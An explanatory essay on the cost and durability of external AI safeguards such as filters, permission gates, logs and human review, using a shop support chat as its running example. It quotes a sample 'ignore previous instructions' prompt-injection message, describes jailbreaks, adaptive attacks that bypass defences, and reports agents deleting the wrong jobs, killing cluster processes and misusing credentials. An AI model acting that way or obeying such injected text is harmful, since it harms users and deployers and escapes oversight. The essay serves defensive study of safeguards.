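# Which external AI safeguards stay useful as models get more capable

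## What external safeguards are and when they pay for themselves

An external safeguard, which people in the industry usually call a guardrail, is any protective component outside an AI model. It may be a filter on the text that goes in or comes out, a limit on what the model can do, a log of what it did, or a person who reviews its work. The models discussed here are large language models, which produce text piece by piece and increasingly use it to operate other software. Training stores what a model has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The company that develops the model, called the lab, can adjust those weights so that the model refuses dangerous requests or follows instructions more faithfully. An external safeguard leaves the weights unchanged and works on whatever passes into or out of the model.

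One reason to add external safeguards is that training can't guarantee how a model will behave. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes the assurance from training as statistical, meaning that training makes bad outputs rarer without making any particular output impossible. External filters are easier to update because the model doesn't need retraining, but they cover only the kinds of harm that their makers defined and labelled.

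The lab that built a model can put safeguards around it, and so can the cloud company that rents out access to it. A guardrail vendor sells safeguards for models it did not build. The deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own product or work, can buy any of these or write its own. Every safeguard costs something and inconveniences someone, and models keep improving, so deployers have to judge which safeguards will still be worth running in a few years and who will supply them.

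### One request through a support chat

For example, an online shop might use a model to answer customers in its support chat. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund on order 123. The shop's harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages what it reads, passes the message through several stages.

An input filter checks the message before the model acts on it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* sketches one for this kind of service. Fixed rules cap the length and match forbidden phrases, a moderation service flags hate and violence, and small language models judge whether the message is safe and on topic. The guide's sample message tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000. If the filter catches it, the user sees a request to try again and the refund tool never runs. The kettle message passes, but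 a question about the height of the Empire State Building would not, because it has nothing to do with the shop. The model can wait for the check to finish or run alongside it. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Guardrails and human review*, recommends waiting where starting the main model would be costly or risky, and running both in parallel where speed matters more.

Next, the harness places the shop's instructions, which developers call the system prompt, before the customer's message. The instructions are to refund damaged goods within 30 days, never discuss other customers, and pass anything above $200 to a colleague. The system prompt costs almost nothing but enforces very little. Ramnauth and colleagues note that a prompt cannot guarantee the behaviour it describes, and that small changes in phrasing or order can change the response considerably.

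The model then reads all of this, looks up the order, drafts a reply and proposes a call to the refund tool. The lab's training already protects against some failures here, so external safeguards are useful only for the rest.

An output filter checks the draft reply before the customer sees it. It might block an abusive sentence or remove another customer's address. *guardscope* (2026) gives as examples Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Presidio, which finds and redacts sensitive data. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak guardrails, found that the same detection model raised markedly fewer false alarms when given both the request and the reply than when given the request alone, presumably because many alarming requests get harmless answers.

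Format and fact checks use ordinary code to verify things that need no judgement, such as whether order 123 exists, whether it belongs to this customer, and whether the refund exceeds the price paid. Some tools go further and restrict the model's choice of next word so that its output always fits a required format, but a correctly formatted refund can still go to the wrong order. A fact check compares the reply with the shop's own documents. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), gives an example of the error this is meant to catch. An airline's chatbot contradicted the airline's bereavement policy, and a Canadian court made the airline pay the customer $812.02.

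So far the system has only produced text, but a refund moves money, so the harness stops at a permission gate before the tool runs. With OpenAI's toolkit, the shop can mark a tool as needing approval. The run then pauses and records a pending request instead of running the tool. The shop's software or a staff member approves or rejects the request, and the same run resumes from where it paused. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it only reads data, whether its effect is reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is involved. Many products pass work between several agents, which are models that act through tools over a series of steps. In OpenAI's toolkit, input checks run only on the first agent and output checks only on the agent that writes the final answer. A shop that relied on those alone could leave a refund tool in the middle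 of the chain unchecked, so the documentation advises putting the check next to the tool.

The log records the request, the tool call with its details, and any human override. The shop can use it to reconstruct a bad refund afterwards, but not to prevent one. The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that logging also helps operators spot attempted and successful attacks, ban users or fix the weakness.

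Human reviewers handle the cases that automated safeguards escalate. OpenAI names two triggers for escalation: repeated failure to understand the customer, and actions that are sensitive, irreversible or expensive, such as large refunds. But people can be poor at catching dangerous actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and replaced one routine approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automated gate blocked 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The gap between the testers and the gate may be narrower where reviewers have something to lose, since the testers had none of their own code at stake and Anthropic was making the case for its gate. Still, a clerk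 who approves refunds all day faces the same monotony and may also become less attentive.

| Safeguard | Who can run it | Failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Lab, cloud, vendor, deployer | Attack |
| Instructions | Deployer, with the lab's defaults beneath | Unknown private rule |
| Output filter | Lab, cloud, vendor, deployer | Attack, model error |
| Format and fact checks | Deployer, often with a vendor's or open-source toolkit | Model error, unknown private fact |
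| Permission gate | Deployer, or the lab where it also makes the harness | All four failures below |
| Log | Cloud, vendor, deployer | Need for outside evidence |
| Human review | Deployer | Need for outside evidence, unknown private rule |

Of the safeguards in this table, filters have the most competition among suppliers. Microsoft builds input and output screening into its hosted OpenAI service, and in November 2026 the Agent Security Index directory listed 17 competing products from clouds, security companies and open-source projects under *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*. Being able to run a safeguard is also different from being accountable for it. CoSAI considers a case where an attacker gets past a customer chatbot's guardrails and extracts personal data. It holds the lab accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack, and the cloud for keeping its tenants isolated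 from one another. The application developer is accountable for the guardrails and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the deploying organisation for deciding which data it could reach.

### Four failures

A safeguard's position in the product is a poor guide to how long it will last. The failure it addresses is a better one.

Sometimes the model could not do the task. It misread the date on a receipt, or produced a refund request that the payment system could not parse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission gate in the company's coding agent, calls this kind of failure an honest mistake, as when the agent deletes a shared resource, thinking it is a test copy.

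In other cases the model could have done the task but did not know a private fact or rule. The shop's 30-day limit is not in any training data, and the shop may have changed it last week. In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else. A better model would still lack the missing fact, although it might notice the gap and ask.

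Some failures are attacks, in which somebody deliberately tries to make the model go wrong. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get help the model is meant to refuse, for instance by having it play a character without rules. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or a supplier's email, to turn the model against its user or deployer. The user is often the victim. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and keeps "direct prompt injection" for users who try to override the deployer's instructions themselves. Injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so nothing firmly separates text to obey from text to summarise. NIST compares it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw that let text typed into a web form run as a database command. It also advises designers to assume that a model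 exposed to malicious people will at some point produce malicious output.

The last failure is that a model's explanation of its own actions is not independent evidence when a customer disputes a refund or an auditor asks why the shop paid it. Anthropic designed its gate with this in mind. The gate receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but none of the agent's commentary, so that a persuasive rationale cannot sway the decision. The extreme case is a model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic had not seen that in practice when it described the gate, but listed it among the reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

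Many safeguards serve more than one of these purposes. A permission gate blocks a wrongful refund whether the cause was a misread receipt or a planted instruction. If models stopped misreading receipts, the gate would be less valuable, but it would still block refunds caused by planted instructions.

### What a safeguard is worth

Security engineers faced the same problem decades ago with intrusion detection, software that monitors a computer system for break-ins. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) combines the costs of a detector's mistakes with the prior probability of an attack into one expected cost. The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards.

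A safeguard's detection rate, d, is the share of harmful items that it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless items that it flags. A filter strict enough to catch nearly everything harmful will also catch much that only looks harmful. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) put an input filter in front of a model and sent it 520 harmful prompts. The model answered 349 of them without the filter and 2 with it. On a separate set of 250 safe prompts, the filter raised refusals from 1.2% to 10.8%. Test-makers choose such safe prompts because they sound dangerous, so the false-positive rate on a shop's ordinary traffic should be far lower.

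Anthropic's gate eases the conflict by working in two stages. A fast yes-or-no check, instructed to err towards blocking, wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower check that reasons step by step then re-examines only the actions the first one flagged. Together they wrongly stopped 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. Adding the second check therefore cut false alarms about twentyfold but let more dangerous actions through. The miss rates are rough because the sample held only 52 dangerous actions.

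The value of a safeguard per request is then

V = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·b − k

where p is the chance that a request would end in failure without the safeguard, L the loss per failure, b the cost of one false alarm and k the cost of running the check once. The first term is the loss avoided. The second is the price of bothering people who did nothing wrong.

Suppose the shop handles a million requests with a filter for which d = 0.95, f = 0.003, b = $1 and k = $0.0001. These figures are invented. If one request in 1,000 would go wrong and each failure would cost $50, the filter stops 950 of the 1,000 failures and saves $47,500. It also stops 2,997 harmless requests, which costs the shop $2,997, and running it costs $100.

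| Chance of failure (p) | Loss per failure (L) | Losses avoided | Cost of false alarms | Running cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $50 | $47,500 | $2,997 | $100 | +$44,403 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50 | $475 | $3,000 | $100 | −$2,625 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $50,000 | $475,000 | $3,000 | $100 | +$471,900 |

When the model improves a hundredfold, the filter goes from a bargain to a waste of money without having changed at all. To find the crossover, set V to zero and collect the terms in p:

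p* = (f·b + k) / (d·L + f·b) = 0.0031 / 47.503 ≈ 0.000065

or about 1 in 15,000. Below that failure rate the shop should switch the filter off. Since f·b is tiny next to d·L, there is a handier version of the rule: the filter pays whenever the expected loss per request, p times L, exceeds about a third of a cent.

A more capable model fails less often, which lowers p, but deployers also trust it with larger jobs, which raises L. In one incident that Anthropic reports from its own offices, an agent in a long session tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of processors. The automated gate stopped it. One such failure would cost more than a great many mistaken kettle refunds. If L is $50,000, the break-even rate falls to about 1 in 15 million.

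Once failures are rare, false alarms matter much more than missed detections. At a failure rate p of 1 in 100,000, raising the detection rate d from 0.95 to 1 adds $25 per million requests, while cutting the false-alarm rate f by 90% saves $2,700 and turns the loss into a gain of $75. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows the same effect in a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which are affected by two break-ins. Even if the detector catches all 20, a third of its alarms are false at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop responding long before that. In the shop's case, about one alarm in four is real when p is 1 in 1,000, and about one in 300 when p is 1 in 100,000. If people have to act on the alarms, the effective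 detection rate falls as the model gets better, because more of the alarms are false and people stop responding to them.

The cost of a false alarm varies just as widely. A customer whom the filter turns away may not come back. When Anthropic's gate wrongly blocks a command, the agent usually retries once and finds another route. If b is one cent instead of a dollar, the shop's filter gains $345 per million requests even at p = 1 in 100,000, and breaks even at about 1 in 365,000. Running costs seldom determine whether a safeguard pays for itself. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that the differences in delay and price between filters were an ordinary trade-off against accuracy, and identified false positives as the greater concern, since most real use is harmless.

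The inputs to the formula are easy to get wrong. Each has to measure what the safeguard adds to the model's own behaviour. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an unprotected model already refused 8% of harmless test prompts, and an added instruction that primed it to refuse raised the figure to 39%, so the instruction itself added 31 percentage points to f. Similarly, the detection rate d should be measured on the harmful requests that the model has already let through. NIST warns that detectors may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor, in which case a d measured on all harmful requests is too high. And where the failure is an attack, neither p nor d stays constant, since attackers can look for whatever the filter misses.

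### Two ways to become redundant

A safeguard can stop being worth buying because the model fails so rarely that p drops below the break-even rate. The check then isn't worth running, whoever supplies it. Another reason is absorption, which happens when a lab or platform builds into its own product a safeguard that others used to sell separately. The model still fails and the safeguard still protects against those failures, but a separate seller has less to offer.

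Anthropic's permission gate is an example of absorption. In August 2026 the company made the gate the default in its coding agent for most individual and team subscribers and stopped charging them for the extra computation. The gate now runs more often, and a vendor selling a similar product has to compete with a free one that is already switched on.

The formula shows how hard it is for a vendor to compete with a built-in filter. At p = 1 in 1,000, a filter was worth $44,403 per million requests to the shop. If the cloud now includes that filter at no charge, it stops 950 of the 1,000 failures and leaves 50. A vendor's equally good filter, placed behind it, would catch about 47 of those and save $2,375, but false alarms and running costs would come to $3,100. The shop would lose roughly $700 by adding it, even if the vendor gave it away. The loss is larger if both filters tend to miss the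 same attacks. The add-on pays for itself only if it catches something the built-in filter wasn't designed to look for, such as a refund that breaks the shop's 30-day rule.

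## The case that better models make add-on safeguards unnecessary

The argument against add-on safeguards is that models fail less often as they improve, so a component added to make up for a weakness becomes pure overhead once the weakness is gone. It can also do damage, because a rule written for a weaker model may stop a more capable one from taking a better approach. On this view, deployers should build as little as possible around the model, expect to throw away most of what they build, and focus on adopting the next model quickly.

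### The bitter lesson

The idea goes back to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use a great deal of computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Chess researchers spent years encoding what people understand about the game, and then a program based on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

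Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who assume a fixed amount of it can get ahead for a while by building their knowledge of the problem into the system. But progress then levels off, and the added complexity makes it harder to use more computation when it becomes available. By analogy, the hand-written corrections in a harness reflect what developers know about last year's model.

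The analogy goes beyond what Sutton wrote. He was explaining how systems become more capable and did not discuss safety or who should be allowed to do what. He also granted that human knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", though he thought they usually did in practice. He was criticizing reliance on built-in knowledge about how to solve a problem, which is different from the rules a system must follow. For example, a chess program that finds its own strategy still has to follow the rules of chess.

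If the essay has a lesson for safeguards, it is mostly about which kind to build. The essay gives a reason to expect a trained classifier to outperform a list of forbidden phrases, since the classifier is itself a product of learning and computation. This doesn't imply that the classifier will also become unnecessary.

### What Anthropic took out

Anthropic engineers provided more direct evidence in 2026, when they described removing parts of their own harnesses. One engineer wanted Claude, the company's model, to work alone for hours and build complete web applications from a prompt of a few sentences.

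An earlier harness for long coding jobs ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model's context window is the amount of text it can read at once, and Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work too early as the window filled. Summarising the earlier text did not fix this, so the harness cleared the window completely and started a fresh agent, which continued from a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. These context resets worked, but they made every run slower, more expensive and more complicated. The problem largely disappeared with the next model, Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's engineer dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls them "dead weight" and warns that such leftovers can hold back a model's performance.

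The new harness divided the work among three agents. A planner expanded the prompt into a full specification. A generator wrote the code in sprints, one feature at a time. An evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would, graded it, and sent the sprint back if any score fell below a threshold. In a first comparison, the engineer asked both a single agent and the full harness for a program for making retro video games. The harness cost more than 20 times as much, but only its game responded to the controls.

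Next the engineer tried to make the harness cheaper. He or she first cut it back radically and added several new ideas. The result was worse than the original, and with so many changes at once, the engineer couldn't tell which parts had mattered. The engineer then removed one component at a time and checked the result after each removal, so that any drop in quality could be traced to that component.

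Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, and the sprints were the first component removed. The new model worked coherently for over two hours without them, in a run that produced a browser-based music program for $124. The planner stayed because without it, the generator started coding immediately and built an application with fewer features.

With Opus 4.5, the applications were at the limit of what the model could do alone, and the evaluator caught problems throughout. Opus 4.6 could do more alone, so the engineer cut the evaluator to one pass at the end of the build and found it unnecessary for tasks the model now did reliably. It still helped on harder parts. In the music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on without recording anything. In the formula, p had fallen for some tasks but not others, so whether the check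 was worth running depended on the build.

By July 2026 the company had made a much larger cut. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that it removed over 80% of the system prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, for its strongest models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. One old rule was to write almost no comments, which was wrong for users who wanted them. The new rule is to match the surrounding code. In Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), Cat Wu of that team explains that weaker models still get the full prompt. Willison also quotes OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6, which reports that leaner prompts raised scores on a sample of internal coding tests by roughly 10–15%. That improvement is good evidence that leftover instructions can do harm.

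The harness experiments are weaker evidence than they may look, because they rest on one engineer's judgement of a few long runs and the model changed halfway through. Anthropic also has an interest in customers believing that its models need little help. Outside researchers have found a similar pattern, but only for some tasks. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a bare harness with a full-featured one across ten models. The full-featured harness led on repairing reported bugs by about 6 percentage points with the weakest of five Qwen models and by 2.67 with the strongest. But only the newest models gained from it consistently when writing whole programs from scratch. An unsuitable harness can also be much worse than none. In *LongHarness Bench* (2026), one harness cut GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy on a search task from 44% to zero, although it slightly helped the same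 model on another task.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) draws on experience building theorem-proving agents to suggest a way to sort these results. Components that compensate for a model's weaknesses tend to become unnecessary as models improve, but the value of components that structure the work, such as separate agents for writing and checking proofs, does not obviously depend on how strong the model is.

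### Why a few trial runs cannot clear a safeguard

People can usually tell when a productivity component is missing, but a missing safeguard usually has no visible effect until it is needed. Without the planner, the application has fewer features, and one run may be enough to notice. But if an agent would delete the wrong database once in 1,000 runs, there is a 98% chance that 20 trial runs without the permission gate will include no such deletion.

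If each run fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. At the music program's price, those runs would cost $372,000. The shop's filter, with $50,000 at stake per failure, had a break-even rate of about 1 in 15 million, so the same confidence would take about 45 million requests without a failure.

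Anthropic's shortening of Claude Code's system prompt shows how hard it is to tell whether a safeguard has become unnecessary. When Claude Code was new, Anthropic gave the model particularly strong guidance to prevent worst cases such as deleted files. Coding evaluations mainly measure whether the agent completes its tasks, so they would almost certainly have missed it if the shorter prompt had raised wrongful deletions from 1 in 100,000 sessions to 1 in 10,000. Claude Code also had an automated permission gate by the time Anthropic shortened the prompt, so the change is weak evidence of how the model would behave with no safeguards.

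A small test can fail to show the value of even an ordinary component. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) removed an exit gate from the harness of a small model. The score on the development tasks did not fall, but the score on tasks held back from development dropped by 0.077.

Removing one component at a time has a further weakness when safeguards overlap. In *Masked Erosion* (2026), So, Liu and Long gave an agent notes containing login details, some of which belonged to another user. Four written rules protected against misuse:

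- label each note with its owner
- check a password against the user's own records before using it
- check the account after logging in
- use only credentials that belong to the person making the request

The experiment measured misuse under all 16 combinations of these rules. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of the first two rules gave enough protection by itself. Deleting a rule led to new misuse in 1.6% of runs when the remaining rules still gave enough protection, and in 42.2% when the deletion left the agent unprotected. A check on four risky tasks would detect the first kind of deletion, which looks harmless, only about 6% of the time.

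So and colleagues then ran automated loops that deleted one rule per round and kept the deletion if the agent did better on a batch of test tasks. One loop also checked every risky task in its batch for new misuse, and it still approved three deletions in a row. The resulting agent misused credentials in 2.5% of runs with the original model and 57.5% with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B.

More testing can make this worse if the test measures only productivity. In a second simulated environment, the researchers made one safeguard slightly reduce the number of tasks completed. The agent stayed protected in all six runs when the loop tested each deletion on 20 tasks, but lost that protection in all six runs when the loop used 40, because the larger batch more reliably detected the small gain from dropping the safeguard.

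Defenders of the view can fairly reply that the worst harm in these experiments appeared after a switch to a weaker model, while their argument is about stronger ones. When So and colleagues tried that stripped-down agent with two stronger models, it misused credentials in at most 5% of runs. Strong models also avoided the harms that the researchers looked for in three other test environments. A deployer who only upgrades may never need the lost overlap, but it might matter to one who sends easy requests to a cheaper model or whose supplier changes the model without notice.

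The researchers propose accepting a deletion only if the agent would still be protected after also losing any one of the remaining safeguards. In the credentials experiment, none of the six loops that used this rule ended unprotected, compared with five of the six that used only task completion to judge deletions. The rule reduced task success where the safeguards themselves got in the way. In a version of the second environment with a tight step limit, it kept three safeguards and lowered task success by 35 percentage points. People who want to strip harnesses down are right that safeguards can hurt performance in this way, and a deployer with little to lose may reasonably refuse that tradeoff.

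A deployer can also estimate how many failures would occur without a safeguard while keeping it running, so the estimate puts no customers at risk. The deployer counts the real failures in the log that the safeguard stopped, then divides that number by the safeguard's detection rate.

### What Anthropic kept

*Agent Harness Design* urges developers to keep asking "what can I stop doing?", but Anthropic is more careful about security boundaries than about the rest of the harness. It suggests asking the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse, and refusing an edit if the file has changed since Claude last read it. It also recommends giving important actions their own tools, partly so that the harness can log and replay them. Anthropic expects developers to re-examine these choices too. For example, it says its automated gate can reduce the need for dedicated tools.

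Better models can also make an existing safeguard too weak. In an early design for its hosted agents, Anthropic ran the code that Claude wrote in the same container as the access tokens for other services, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read them. The obvious fix was to limit what each token could do, but Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that this assumes there are things Claude can't do with a limited token, and that the assumption gets shakier as Claude gets smarter. The company instead moved the tokens out of reach of that code. The reasoning is the same as for the context resets, but here it led to a stronger boundary. Anthropic also keeps a log of each session outside the harness, so the log survives if the harness crashes.

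When Anthropic stopped asking Claude Code users to approve each action, it replaced their approval with another safeguard, an automated gate, and spent months testing it. Besides the study with paid testers, the company had the safety firm Apollo Research attack the gate, which missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Among real sessions that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the gate, though users who choose different settings may also do different work. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

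The Claude Code team was similarly slow to give up human review of its own source code. Wu told Willison that the process took more than six months and began with people reviewing everything. The team let automated review take over particular files once it was catching every issue in them. When a change caused an incident, engineers added that change to the tests for the automated reviewer. A designated owner still manually reviews every change to the most critical parts of the product.

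## The case that some gaps lie outside the model

Better training can only fix what is wrong with the model. Some researchers argue that certain failures have other causes, such as people trying to cause them or rules nobody told the model. They make four arguments, which support different safeguards, so a deployer persuaded by one may still have no reason to buy a product that rests on another.

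### Attackers keep searching

An attacker searches for a request that breaks the model, while an honest customer who wants a refund would only hit on one by accident. An improvement that nearly eliminates accidental failures may therefore only slow the attacker down. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If a new model makes success a hundred times rarer, that chance drops to about 1%, but a script that makes 100,000 attempts brings it back to 63%. Real attackers can do better than this, because they learn from each refusal and share what works.

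*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) cites a study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of them over 90% of the time. Almost no attacks had succeeded in the first reported tests of most of these defences, presumably because those attacks did not adapt to the defence.

This argument gives external filters only limited support. Attackers can adapt to filters too, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues also cite a study in which simple evasion beat six deployed guardrail systems. They put filters that learn to classify text in the same category as model training, because neither offers a guarantee.

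A separate layer is easier to update, and it can also keep track of repeated attempts. A log can show that the same account has already tried 500 times today, while a model that starts each conversation afresh has no record of those attempts. If the shop bans an account after 20 attempts, the attacker with a 1 in 1,000 chance per attempt has only about a 2% chance of succeeding before the ban. How much this helps depends on how hard it is to open another account.

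### No model can infer an arbitrary rule

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goals that developers set for an AI system with an employment contract. An ideal contract would fix the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation, so that the best-paid action was always the one the employer wanted. Nobody can write such a contract, because the parties can't foresee every situation, drafting terms for the ones they do foresee is expensive, and courts can't verify some of the facts the terms would depend on. Sometimes the parties leave gaps deliberately, expecting to renegotiate or let a judge decide once they know more.

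Developers face most of the same obstacles when they write a reward function, the score a system is trained to maximise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call errors in reward functions "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Incomplete contracts still work because law and custom fill in the gaps. In one of the paper's examples, an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase is in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she expects that if she broke it, she would have to pay for the damage, lose future work or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes ignores the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that developers could simply build the right norms into the robot, because norms depend so much on context. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody cares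 about the vase, unless those people consider it sacred. The paper instead proposes research on AI that can consult outside sources of norms, as the worker does.

Language models have probably closed part of this gap since 2018. They are trained on a lot of text about what people expect of movers, and a current model would very likely avoid the vase. But a model can't work out from general knowledge whether the shop's refund limit is 14 days or 30, since both are normal.

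The obvious fix is to put the rule in the system prompt, so the argument supports a separate safeguard only where the deployer can't count on the model to follow the rule or couldn't have written it in advance. Contracts rely on courts to settle cases that nobody foresaw, and a shop can similarly rely on a colleague to decide exceptions.

Contract theory also suggests how training could make the problem worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that rewarding what is easy to measure can divert effort from what isn't. If teachers' pay depends on test scores, they may teach to the test. Similarly, a support model trained to resolve as many chats as possible might learn to approve refunds too readily, and a more capable model might learn this more thoroughly.

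### Nobody can vouch for themselves

Suppose the shop's purchasing agent negotiates with a supplier's agent. The supplier's model may be excellent, but the shop can't inspect the agent's instructions or filters, and a dishonest supplier would offer the same assurances as an honest one. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that no party can rely on another's guardrails. They propose enforcing rules at the point where one agent's action affects another, using a record that every party can check.

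They tested this in a simulated town where agents running on Grok models could talk, work, vote, steal and set fire to buildings. In one study the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which also hosted the central service that checked everyone's actions. With an honest host there were no crimes. A cheating host let through 71 crimes by its own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and confirmed all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents. When each organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same kinds of cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in 10 runs.

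The study illustrates the argument but can't show how often a real host would cheat, since the researchers made this one cheat. They had also helped design the record system they were testing, and the agents had no way to attack it. Still, the argument doesn't depend on how good the model is, because a better model doesn't make its owner's claims easier for outsiders to check.

The argument also affects who can supply the safeguard. A filter from the lab may protect the shop well, but it is weak evidence for an auditor or a court if the dispute is about the lab's own model. If no outsider needs convincing, as with an internal tool that drafts meeting notes, the argument gives the deployer no reason to buy a safeguard.

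### Code can limit what a model is able to do

Training influences what a model tends to do, but Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that an external limit can restrict what an agent is able to do, "whatever the model is disposed to do". In their simulated town, code checked each action against strict rules before it took effect. Across 18 runs, the code refused 341 attempted crimes, and no crime succeeded. Punishment worked much less well. In one study, the median time between a punishment and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Nearly all the punishments went to a single agent whose prompt encouraged crime, so the figure is weak evidence about agents in general, though a safeguard has to work on such an agent too.

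*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case about robots that use large AI models to see, plan or move. The position paper fairly describes the opposing view that safety belongs inside the model. Training on human feedback can bring a model's behaviour much closer to what users want. Other methods train on written principles or make safety a goal from the earliest stage of training, so that the model considers safety in its own decisions and doesn't have to rely on outside constraints to behave safely.

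Kim and colleagues accept that such training improves typical behaviour. They object that even a well-trained model can fail in a situation unlike those it trained on, and then nothing prevents its decision from reaching the robot's motors. They add that real-world data contain few catastrophic failures, which makes the worst cases hard to train for.

The proposed design has two gates. A decision gate reviews the robot's plan, and an action gate limits each movement command before it reaches the motors, however the model arrived at that command. In one example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot while it was still holding the pan. The decision gate instead lets the robot continue if the action gate can keep it 1 metre from the child, rather than the 0.3 metres needed to avoid a collision.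 The robot then slows down, takes another route and puts the pan down further away.

The example is an illustration, not an experiment, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such gates have limits. A filter on physical movement can't detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous. It also needs a definition of what is unsafe and an accurate model of how the robot moves, and both are often lacking in messy surroundings.

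A shop's code can block a refund above $200, but it can't verify that a kettle arrived cracked. If the code checks each refund separately, it would also allow ten refunds of $150 to the same customer. The argument is strongest where programmers can state the limit exactly, as with money paid out or files deleted.

### When two layers miss the same cases

A second layer helps only if it catches failures that the first one misses. Suppose a model fails once in 1,000 requests and a filter misses 5% of those failures. Then 1 request in 20,000 ends in a failure that neither layer prevents. If the filter shares the model's blind spots and misses half of the failures, the rate is 1 in 2,000, ten times as high.

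A vendor could truthfully advertise a 95% detection rate in both cases. Suppose 10,000 of the shop's million requests are harmful, and the model handles 9,000 of them correctly without help. A filter that flags all of those 9,000 and half of the other 1,000 has a detection rate of 95%, but 9,000 of its 9,500 detections prevent no failure. It can still be worth having. At $50 per failure, with the same false alarms and running costs as before, its net value falls from $44,403 to $21,903 per million requests, and the shop is left with 500 failures instead of 50.

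The overlap is likely to be large when the filter is built from the same model. In the extreme case, a checker that repeats the model's judgement on the same input misses every failure, so the shop pays for it and gains no protection. A second copy can do better if it gets a different question or different information, as Anthropic's permission gate does. But it still has the same gaps in knowledge, and wording that fools one copy may well fool the other.

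Kim and colleagues say that a guardrail should share no parameters or training objectives with the model it monitors, and as little training data as possible. Buying the filter from another company may not achieve this because, as they acknowledge, models from different developers can overlap in training data, design and evaluation methods, and may therefore fail together. They call for ways to measure this shared risk.

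Ordinary code largely avoids the problem. A check that a refund doesn't exceed the price paid may contain a bug, but there is little reason for the bug to affect the same requests that confuse a language model.

### What a weak filter cannot do

External filters have limits too, and some of these are mathematical. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models, no fast filter on the input can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their proof makes four main assumptions:

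- the filter runs much faster than the model
- the filter's makers can test the model with prompts, but the filter can't use the model's weights
- harmless prompts are highly varied, and the filter has to let nearly all of them through
- time-lock puzzles exist

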